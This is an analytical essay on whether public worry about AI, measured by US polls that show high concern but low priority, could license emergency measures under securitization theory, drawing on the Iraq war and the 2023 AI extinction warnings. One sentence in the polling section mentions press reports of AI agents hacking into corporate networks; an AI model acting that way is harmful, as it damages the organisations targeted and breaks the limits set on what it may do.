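# Public worry about AI, its low priority for voters, and whether it can license emergency measures

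## How a warning about survival becomes an emergency

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations in Copenhagen introduced the idea around 1989, and others have since applied it to migration, epidemics and climate change. Since 2023 a number of scientists and company heads have made the same kind of claim about artificial intelligence (AI), warning that it could destroy human civilization or kill everyone. Most Americans polled about AI say that it worries them and that they want government to regulate it. Yet few name it among the country's most important problems, and few press their politicians about it. The theory, the polls and the conduct of legislators all bear on whether such a public could license emergency measures. The evidence is mostly American and may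 not apply to other countries.

### From ordinary politics to emergency

As the Cold War ended, security scholars disagreed about whether to study only the use of military force or to add poverty, migration and the collapse of states. Ole Wæver, then at Copenhagen's Conflict and Peace Research Institute, thought a widened list would keep growing until it included every social problem. He asked instead how something becomes a security problem. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* traces his answer to the philosopher John L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences change the world instead of describing it, as when a person gets married by saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver thought the word "security" worked in a similar way, since a leader who calls something a threat to the nation's security also claims a right to use whatever means will stop it.

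Wæver developed this into a full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. They place issues at three levels, from lowest to highest. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and nobody debates it in public. Governments make decisions and spend money on a politicized issue, and parties argue over it as usual. A securitized issue has moved beyond ordinary politics because people have come to see it as a threat to survival that cannot wait for normal procedures.

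The 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates the theory. For more than a decade, Iraq's weapons had been a politicized issue, handled through inspections, sanctions and diplomacy. President George W. Bush then argued that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction and could use them against the United States. In the Copenhagen School's vocabulary, Bush was the securitizing actor, the one who declares a threat to survival, and his claim was a securitizing move. The United States was the referent object, the thing said to be under threat. The audience was the people whose acceptance would allow him to act, and the extraordinary measure was the invasion of a country that had not attacked. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) counts the move as a success because Bush persuaded a majority of Americans to accept his view of the weapons.

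Investigators later found no such stockpiles, but the example still holds because the theory concerns how people come to agree on a threat, whether or not they are right. Whether anyone has securitized AI is therefore a separate question from whether AI really endangers humanity.

A securitizing move can also fail. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". They argued that acceptance is more likely, but not guaranteed, when the speaker has standing and circumstances are favourable. Acceptance can also come from different groups. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, took his country into the Iraq war without the backing of public opinion but with a vote of Parliament. The political scientist Paul Roe used the case to distinguish moral support, which is agreement that a threat is real and action justified, from formal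 support, which is authorization by the body with the power to grant it. Scholars still disagree about how much of either an audience must give and how to tell whether it has.

According to Baele and Thomson, the Copenhagen School's founders feared that emergencies limit debate and let those in power bypass democratic procedure, and Wæver thought it generally better to return issues to ordinary political bargaining. The audience's consent is the theory's one check on emergency power, and that check would be very weak if a leader could count any vague public unease as consent.

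### When the thing under threat is humanity

Most securitizing moves concern a state or a nation, but warnings about AI concern everyone. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) proposed the term macrosecuritization for cases where the referent object is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. The Copenhagen School had until then concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because these easily see each other as threats and partly because claims made on behalf of the whole world have trouble finding an audience. Unlike a nation, humanity has no legislature to address and no official with a mandate to speak for it.

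Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states so seldom take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. He found that attempts to win such action have repeatedly failed, mainly because the great powers treat the danger as a question of national security and come to fear their rivals more than the danger. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his abstract, which lists three case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI from 2014 onward. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) reach a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons and climate change, finding many attempts and no successes.

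Sears's explanation gives ordinary citizens a small role, since it rests on the balance of power between states, the influence of domestic groups over governments, and leaders' own beliefs. If he is right, a government could still decide that letting a rival get ahead was the greater danger, even if the public fully accepted the warnings about AI. Public acceptance might then be necessary for an emergency measure but not sufficient.

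Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that speaking for humanity is already a securitizing move, since it assumes a single "we" with shared interests and invites whoever claims to protect that "we" to decide what protection requires. They also distinguish threats, which are urgent because they loom and have direct causes, from risks, which concern the conditions under which harm might later arise and can be distant and uncertain. People have usually described the danger from AI as a risk, which may make it sound less urgent to someone who is also thinking about rent.

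### The two warnings of 2023

Two texts published ten weeks apart brought the claim about AI to a wide public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures within days, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds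 of signatories in open letter*. The letter's page later listed 31,810 signatures.

In the theory's terms, the letter is a fairly complete securitizing move. Its signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", which supplies a referent object, and they proposed a remedy with a deadline. It is less clear how extraordinary that remedy was. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not seeking a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. Much of the rest of the letter proposes ordinary regulation, including new agencies, audits, liability rules and public money for safety research. Only the moratorium might count as an extraordinary measure, and even that depends largely on how a government imposed it. A moratorium that a legislature debated and passed like any other bill would be severe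 but would follow the rules of normal politics, while one imposed by emergency decree would not.

The second text was a single sentence of 22 words. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. According to *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), by the German broadcaster DW, the sponsors said that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks and that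 a short text might open up discussion.

The signatories of the May statement made a starker claim than those of the March letter and asked for less. They explicitly warned of extinction but proposed no measures, which is probably one reason so many people could sign. It is hard to say what accepting the statement committed anyone to, beyond the view that the subject deserved more attention. It is also odd that laboratory heads signed. Securitizing actors usually point at an enemy, or at least at something outside their control, but three of these signatories were warning about a technology that their own companies were building.

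The people behind the two texts held no public office that would have let them order a pause, and the six months passed without one. Some politicians did take up the theme. Hobson and Corry note that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed existential risk with heads of AI companies in 2023, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) record that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament that September. A speech by the head of the Commission carries more authority than an open letter, but it is still a securitizing move, which others have to accept.

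Many experts rejected the claim. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold assertions that often lacked support. They also describe critics who think the subject draws attention and money away from AI's current harms, such as its use in policing vulnerable groups. People who hear experts contradict one another have a reason to withhold judgment, or to agree in general terms without going further.

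In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. Its more than 134,000 signatories want the ban to stay until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The Copenhagen School asks whether an audience has consented to an emergency measure, but here the public's consent is a condition for lifting it.

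### Concern and priority

Evidence of the public's own view comes mainly from polls, which measure at least two things, concern and priority. Concern is what people say about an issue when a pollster raises it, such as whether it worries them, how dangerous they think it is, and whether they would support rules. Priority, which political scientists call salience, is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues.

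Suppose a pollster asks people whether an issue is important, and 70% say yes. When the pollster asks the same people to name the most important problem facing the country, 1% name that issue. At least 69% of them therefore think the issue is important but think something else is more important.

The two results do not conflict, because a person can call twenty issues important but can rank only one first. If twenty issues each won 70% agreement, their shares of first place could still total no more than 100%, an average of at most 5% each. An issue at 1% would be well behind even among problems that most people take seriously.

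Neither number measures mobilization, which means acting on an opinion, such as by voting on it, donating, protesting or writing to a representative. The 10 people who put the issue first might all vote on it. They would then be what political scientists call an issue public, a minority that cares strongly about one subject and acts on it. A legislator may have more to fear from those 10 than from the 690.

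Nuclear weapons produced a similar gap long before AI did. Surveys from the Cold War and from recent years suggest that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. People can evidently believe that something may kill them and still vote on other issues, such as prices and jobs. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* discusses these surveys. It is a forum post summarizing *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of the atomic bomb that builds on Sears.

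It is hard to know which of the two numbers matters for securitization theory. Backers of emergency measures can point to the 70%, much as the Center for AI Safety told reporters in May 2023 that most Americans in a recent poll saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. A sceptic can point to the 1% and reply that an emergency is supposed to come before other business, and these respondents did not put AI first. They said yes to a question that someone else raised, but they were more worried about other things. It is unclear whether such agreement counts as acceptance when the public is not pressing for action.

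## What securitization theory requires of an audience

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made securitization depend on an audience's acceptance, but they said little about how to recognize that acceptance. Their 1998 book describes the audience as the people whom a speaker tries to convince that an issue calls for exceptional procedures. The threat claim need only "gain enough resonance" for someone to be able to defend emergency measures. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that this does not specify how much resonance is enough or what would show it. Wæver later conceded that the term "audience" needed "a better definition and probably differentiation".

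The book is also unclear about whether securitization requires emergency action. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, collects the conflicting passages. In one, emergency action is a component of securitization. In another, the founders say they do not insist that an emergency measure be adopted, only that someone argue that there is a threat and win enough acceptance. Elsewhere they say that success depends on the audience alone. Floyd suggests reconciling these passages by treating an issue as securitized when the audience accepts the threat, and the securitization as successful only when someone then takes extraordinary measures against it.

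A public that agrees but does not act could therefore meet the theory's requirement or fail it. If resonance is enough, a government only has to be able to point to the public's view when it breaks a rule, and a majority that tells pollsters AI might threaten humanity would probably be enough. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, read the theory's founders more strictly, as requiring the audience to agree that the threat is existential and also to support the extraordinary measures the speaker proposes. A person could believe that AI might cause human extinction and still oppose a presidential order to shut laboratories down, and a poll that asked only about the danger would miss that opposition.

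### Moral and formal support

The distinction between moral and formal support comes from a 2005 article by the political scientist Thierry Balzacq. In his example, a government that wants to go to war seeks moral support from the public and formal support from the institution with the legal power to mandate military action. By this standard, a majority that thinks AI endangers humanity and that action is justified has given moral support, even if nobody marches or writes to Congress. It has not given formal support, which the public can do only through a referendum.

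The public and parliament are both audiences in Roe's (2008) *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*. The public can help establish that an issue is a matter of security, but parliament decides whether the extraordinary means are acceptable. Roe thinks parliament's decision matters more. He describes securitization as a stage of identification followed by a stage of mobilization. By mobilization he means winning approval for the means of dealing with the threat, not voters acting on their opinions.

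### Britain and Iraq, 2002–03

Roe's case was the British decision to join the invasion of Iraq. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, which claimed that Iraqi forces could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. That November the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to disarm, and weapons inspectors returned. Blair argued over the following months that the danger was too serious to leave to further inspections.

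Many Britons accepted part of this argument. In MORI surveys shortly before the invasion, about three quarters said they would back British participation if inspectors found proof of banned weapons and the Security Council voted for force. With neither, only about a quarter would. People seemed willing to treat Iraq as a threat, but most would not accept war on Blair's terms. In February 2003, police estimated that at least 750,000 people marched against the war in London. An ICM poll for *The Guardian* in mid-March found 38% in favour of military action and 44% against.

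On 18 March, the House of Commons rejected, by 396 votes to 217, an amendment stating that nobody had yet made the case for war, although 139 of Blair's own Labour MPs supported the amendment. MPs then approved, by 412 to 149, the government's motion allowing it to use "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq. The invasion began two days later. Blair had formal support by a wide margin, while the public was still divided. *‘Securitization’ revisited* uses the episode to ask whether a threat can come to dominate politics without the audience's explicit assent.

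Most of the shift towards public support followed the decision. About a week after the vote, with British troops already fighting, ICM found 54% in favour and 30% against. A researcher who looked only at that poll might wrongly conclude that the public had licensed the war. The date of a poll therefore matters a good deal when researchers use it as evidence of consent.

Parliament's vote was enough to authorize war even though the British public was divided and opponents of the war were highly active. This is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on public opinion as a check on emergency measures for AI. A legislature could presumably authorize such a measure just as easily with a quiet majority behind it, but that majority could not authorize one without the legislature.

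The word "formal" also fits the British case less neatly than it first appears. British prime ministers can send troops abroad under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name, so Blair needed the vote for political reasons, not legal ones. Wertman and Kaunert call an audience legal when the state's rules make its agreement necessary, and political when the leader or the audience itself perceives its agreement as necessary. The Commons of 2003 looks more like a political audience. By the same reasoning, the American public becomes an audience for AI emergencies when politicians believe they cannot proceed without its agreement, and they have little reason to believe this when the public rarely mentions AI.

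Leaders' own judgement also mattered a lot. Germany faced the same American arguments as Britain but stayed out of the Iraq War. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024), a conference paper, attributes the difference to the individual choices of Blair and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder.

### Audiences with different standards

A government may have to persuade others besides voters and legislators. Drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre, Mark Salter distinguishes four settings in which a leader might make a threat claim: popular, elite, technocratic and scientific. Each has its own rules about who may speak with authority and what counts as a good argument, so a speech that rouses a party conference may not persuade a panel of scientists.

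Salter's example is Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search personal data for signs of terrorism. It failed in 2003 when the Senate rejected it, despite support from the defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee. Salter counts the Senate as the popular audience. That choice is debatable, but if it is right, public worry about AI hardly counts unless it reaches senators. According to Floyd, Salter also requires public debate and new powers for whoever raised the alarm. Americans' worry about AI meets only part of this standard. Experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so the scientific setting has not clearly accepted the claim either.

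Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert start from political scientist John Kingdon's model, in which problems, policies and politics develop as separate streams. Other decision-makers have to recognize the problem. Specialists and technocrats, who respond to knowledge and efficiency, have to accept the policy. The politics stream includes the public mood, pressure groups, popular campaigns and election results. Léonard and Kaunert use the model to explain why Britain failed in 2003 to win backing for processing asylum seekers in centres outside the European Union.

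Of these accounts, this one comes closest to separating concern from mobilization. A majority worried about AI supplies the public mood, but much less of the model's other elements if few people join campaigns or choose candidates over the issue. The model leaves open how much mood could compensate for missing pressure, and an official could reasonably argue that a strong and lasting mood is enough.

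Wertman and Kaunert object that this approach can add audiences without limit and never explain why some are essential and others optional. *‘Securitization’ revisited* addresses this by looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers someone to act. For a new American law on AI, that would be Congress. The public's role would then be indirect and depend on whether members of Congress cared what it thought.

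### An active audience, or none at all

Adam Côté argued in 2016 that, besides approving or refusing, audiences respond in ways that can change both the meaning of the threat and the policies leaders choose. Balzacq, introducing the 2011 collection *Securitization Theory*, draws a similar contrast between an audience that merely receives a speech and one formed through interaction with the speaker. The people who marched in London in 2003 were an active audience in this sense, even though they did not stop the Iraq war. Opposition within Labour helped make the Commons vote a real risk for Blair.

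Côté's view suggests asking what the public has contributed to the claim about AI or to the proposed remedies. Poll respondents contribute rather little, since they choose among answers someone else wrote. They would contribute more if legislators changed their proposals in response to the results, but that influence would depend on the legislators' willingness to listen.

Floyd goes the other way and drops the audience from the theory. She has called the audience "a normative concept in analytical disguise", meaning that it reflects how Wæver thinks security policy ought to work rather than how it does. She builds on Balzacq's objection that if saying "security" performs the act, the act cannot also depend on an audience accepting it. She also finds the founders inconsistent, because they held that security is whatever people in politics make of it but let scholars decide which cases count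 as successful.

Floyd replaces audience acceptance with three conditions. Someone identifies a threat that justifies a response. That person, or someone acting on their instructions, then changes their behaviour. Finally, they justify the change by citing that threat. The change need not be extraordinary, and scholars can check its connection to the threat by looking for statements of the form "we are doing this to deal with that".

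Floyd also separates securitizing moves, which only people who can act on the threat or order others to act can make, from what she calls securitizing requests, which come from everyone else. By that standard, most signatories of the 2023 warnings about AI made requests. The laboratory heads are harder to classify. If one of them had halted a training run and given the danger of extinction as the reason, the company would arguably have securitized AI internally, regardless of public opinion.

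Wertman and Kaunert agree with Côté that Floyd's argument reads the Copenhagen School selectively. Floyd's conditions do seem easier to apply than a search for resonance. But they help establish that securitization has happened, and leave open whether anyone had the right to do it. Someone who accepts her account can still ask whether the public agreed when judging whether the securitization was legitimate.

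The table applies each account to a public that tells pollsters it accepts the danger but does little about it.

| Account | What counts as acceptance | Does this public pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) | Enough resonance to make emergency measures defensible; on the strict reading, support for the measures as well | Probably on the loose reading; on the strict one, only if it also supports the measures |
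| Balzacq (2005) | Moral support from the public, formal support from the institution with legal power | It gives moral support only |
| Roe | Public agreement that the issue concerns security, then parliamentary approval of the means | It passes the first stage; a legislature must complete the second |
| Salter (2008, 2011) | Agreement in each relevant setting, public debate and new powers | In part, and less if the Senate stands in for the people |
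| Léonard and Kaunert (2011) | Agreement among decision-makers and specialists, plus mood, campaigns and elections | It supplies the mood and little else |
| Côté (2016) | Taking part in defining the threat and the response | Mostly not |
| Wertman and Kaunert | Support from audiences that law or political perception makes necessary | Only if politicians think they need it |
| Floyd | None; the actor changes behaviour and cites the threat | The question does not arise |

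These scholars disagree less than the table may suggest. Nearly all of them would grant that quiet agreement helps a government that wants to act. Apart from the loosest reading of the 1998 book, and Floyd, who requires no agreement at all, none of them explains how quiet agreement could be enough without someone else's decision.

### When only great powers can accept

These accounts are harder to apply to threats against humanity. Balzacq and Roe could assume a state whose laws and customs settle who may authorize a war. The UN Security Council is the closest thing the world as a whole has to such an authority, and any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions.

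Sears therefore treated the great powers as the deciding audience. He traced failed attempts at macrosecuritization to these states' lack of agreement that a threat to humanity existed and that it called for extraordinary action. This choice makes sense because great powers usually control the most dangerous technology, so a ban without them would leave much of the danger in place. They can also refuse to take part with little fear of punishment.

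For AI, the decisive audience would mainly be the governments of the United States and China, which would both have to accept the threat at about the same time. American voters have no say in what Chinese leaders believe, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out.

American voters still have a role, since a determined public can affect leaders' beliefs and the influence of domestic groups, both of which Sears also thought mattered. A treaty would also need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, a formal audience that voters elect.

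Voters may also influence which threat their government acts on. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) counted how often ideas such as risk, regulation and adversaries appeared together in 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organizations and news outlets. Technical organizations tended to present AI as a danger to all of humanity that required countries to cooperate. Most government texts described either adversaries and the need for urgent action, or risks that agencies could manage through regulation. The sample is small and contains no evidence of what the public believed, but it does show that Americans have heard several claims about AI and security that call for different responses.

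Someone who thinks AI could end civilization may also think that the United States must build it before China does. If that person tells a pollster that AI is dangerous, the answer is equally compatible with a treaty and a race. If Sears is right that governments tend to choose national security over the safety of humanity, a quiet public leaves them free to cite its fears in support of the race.

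### Whether silence can count as consent

Whether or not quiet agreement does license emergency powers, there is a reasonable case that it should. Governments do most things without anyone marching in favour of them. If only active citizens could consent, the power to authorize emergencies would pass to people with spare time and strong feelings, who may not be typical. A fast-moving danger might also leave no time for a movement to form. Some people may stay quiet because they assume officials and scientists will deal with such a technical danger, and their silence is then a kind of delegation.

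The argument from delegation proves less than it seems to, because trusting officials to handle a problem usually means trusting them to handle it within the rules. A patient who lets a surgeon choose the treatment still has to consent to the operation. Poll respondents who agree that AI is dangerous may not have had any particular emergency measure in mind, or considered what they would have to give up for it.

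Consent also matters partly because people can withdraw it. A public that pays little attention to an issue may not notice when an emergency has outlasted the reason for it, and so may not punish the government for prolonging it. That public is poorly placed to supervise the powers it supposedly agreed to, which seems to me the most serious objection to counting silence as consent.

Baele and Thomson quote Wæver's 1995 warning that "power holders" can always try to use securitization to gain control over an issue. Wæver's first paper on the subject, written in 1989, gave more space to desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics, than to securitization. He was thinking of a Europe that might escape the habits of the Cold War. Later critics have added that emergencies tend to hinder long-term policy and lead people to blame particular groups.

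People who raise an alarm may also have mixed motives. Floyd notes that securitizing actors can gain status, a purpose and funding from a threat, and that their measures may benefit themselves more than the people they claim to protect. The laboratory heads who signed the 2023 statement are open to this suspicion, since an emergency regime might protect leading firms from new competitors, whatever its sponsors intended.

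The question matters in practice in the United States because existing statutes let a president declare a national emergency without a new vote in Congress. Congress would have given its formal support decades earlier, when it passed those statutes. Defenders of the declaration might then have little besides opinion polls to show that anyone had consented to this particular emergency.

However, there are options between ordinary politics and rule by decree. Floyd points out that liberal democracies seldom suspend the law in an emergency. They more often pass new laws, grant new powers or assign existing security agencies to a new problem, and she counts all of these as exceptional. Roe has argued in later work that fast-tracked legislation can be part of extraordinary politics. On this view, a moratorium on AI training could be an emergency measure even if a legislature passed it. Quiet public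 agreement might justify bringing such a bill forward quickly. A recorded vote, after a debate about costs, would then provide the consent that a poll cannot, and an expiry date would require legislators to seek that consent again.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather keep AI in conventional policymaking, which they think allows more durable and cooperative responses. Wæver also generally prefers ordinary politics. But ordinary politics tends to reward people who make demands. Legislators can put off a danger that most of their constituents acknowledge but almost none mention, and may do so for years without political consequences.

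## What people say when asked about AI

Pollsters have measured three attitudes to AI that news reports often merge: general worry, belief that AI could wipe out humanity, and support for regulation. General worry may be about jobs, privacy or children as easily as survival, and people can support regulation without ever having thought about extinction. Securitization theory is mostly concerned with the belief about extinction, because the 2023 signatories asked the public to accept that claim.

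A headline can merge belief in a risk with fear of it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity, but people can think so without being terrified. In the same week of September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans polled saw a moderate risk, which sounds much calmer.

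### General worry

Most surveys capture a single moment, so comparable figures over several years are rare, according to Our World in Data. One exception is the work of the Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organization in Washington. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally.

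*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, and the open letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in March and May 2023. The chatbot, the warnings or the press coverage of both could have caused the rise.

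Other pollsters, asking different questions, report larger changes in opinion. In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans in a March 2026 poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026), however, reported that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

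A common complaint about AI is that it is developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, in which 64% of adults called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the "too fast" share at 59% in a Fox News poll that January, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) puts it at 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Because the figures come from three different pollsters, they are poor evidence that the share rose and fell during the year.

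Much of the worry is about matters other than survival. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on employment. People also tend to think AI is riskier for society than for themselves. In a 2025 survey of 2,519 people by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought so for themselves.

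### Belief that AI could end humanity

In April 2023, soon after the open letter appeared, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov had first asked them about a pause in AI development and mentioned the letter's fear of "profound risks", which could have alarmed them. It therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens, in which it asked about the pause later, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, but 46% were again very or somewhat concerned.

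That July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement itself for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 70% agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares this result with later uses of the same wording. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) found that 56% of Americans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

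Two polls from the autumn of 2026 put the share higher. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos found that 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. That share was roughly the same as in August 2025, even though the press had since reported AI agents hacking into corporate networks. People who already believed that AI could get out of control may have taken those reports as confirmation, and others may not have connected a hacked company with human extinction.

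A much smaller share thinks extinction is likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports 27% among 3,008 registered voters.

### Support for regulation

Majorities for regulation are generally larger. Eichen and colleagues found that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI. When Annenberg asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, 68% said too little and 8% said too much. Annenberg had interviewed most of the same people four months earlier, when 65% said too little. The difference is small enough to be chance. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

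More people want AI regulated than believe it threatens human extinction, so many supporters of regulation must have other reasons. In Rowland's *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, David Byler, head of research at the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, suggests that most people do not work in AI, so they expect to lose nothing if government restricts it. Few pollsters mention a downside to regulation, but Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour. However, many Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they are unlikely to see slower development as a downside.

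Support for regulation is also weak evidence of support for restricting AI through presidential emergency powers. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, only 11% chose the president, while 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The question was about ordinary oversight, however, and voters might answer differently in a crisis.

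The table gives the main American results. Quotation marks enclose pollsters' exact words, and the other questions are paraphrases.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General worry** | | | |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | How worried are you about AI? | 63% extremely or very |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" excited or concerned | 52% more concerned than excited |
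| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast |
| **Belief in extinction risk** | | | |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI could bring about "the end of the human race"? | 46% very or somewhat |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Agree or disagree: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | 70% agreed |
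| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Adults | Will AI threaten the future of humanity? | 56% yes |
| Noble Predictive Insights, 15–18 April 2025 | 2,527 registered voters | Choose one of several positions on AI's dangers and regulation | 33% threat to humanity, 31% threat to jobs |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
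| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
| **Support for regulation** | | | |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Adults | Should government strictly regulate AI? | 58% yes |
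| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little |

### How wording changes the answer

People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. This probably accounts for some of the 70% who endorsed the extinction statement in 2023. The statement also puts AI beside dangers that people already take seriously. Even so, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, according to Kestin and Soares.

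People can also agree with both sides of an argument. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults to judge reasons for and against building superhuman AI. Of these, 66% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to build it, and 67% said solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it, so at least 33% accepted both. The two answers are compatible, but quoting only the 66% makes it sound as if two-thirds of the public had weighed the question and decided against the technology.

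Noble Predictive Insights asked voters to choose one of several positions on AI. A third (33%) chose the position that AI threatens humanity and the federal government must regulate it. Another 31% chose the position that AI will eliminate many jobs but is not a threat to humanity, and that the government must regulate it. The remaining positions ruled out regulation, with or without new help for people who lose their jobs, and drew a total of 20%, while 14% of voters were unsure. The 64% who wanted regulation were split almost evenly over the reason for it.

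Noble's 33% and the 56% from UMass date from the same month. Part of the gap may come from the samples, since Noble polled registered voters through an opt-in panel and text messages, but Noble's question format probably matters more. A voter who feared for both jobs and humanity had to choose between them, and a voter who saw a threat to humanity but opposed regulation had no matching option. Noble's figure is probably too low as a measure of belief, and the UMass figure may be too high because agreeing required no trade-off.

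The strength of the claim seems to affect answers even more than the format does. Majorities of 62% and 73% say yes when asked whether AI *could* put humanity at risk, but 27% do when asked whether extinction is *likely*. A person could consistently say yes to the first and no to the second, just as homeowners insure against fires they do not expect. Advocates who cite the larger figures and sceptics who cite the smaller one may therefore be describing the same people.

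Pollsters also choose which answers to add together. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI. That figure included 42% who were only somewhat concerned, so counting only stronger concern would have given 38%.

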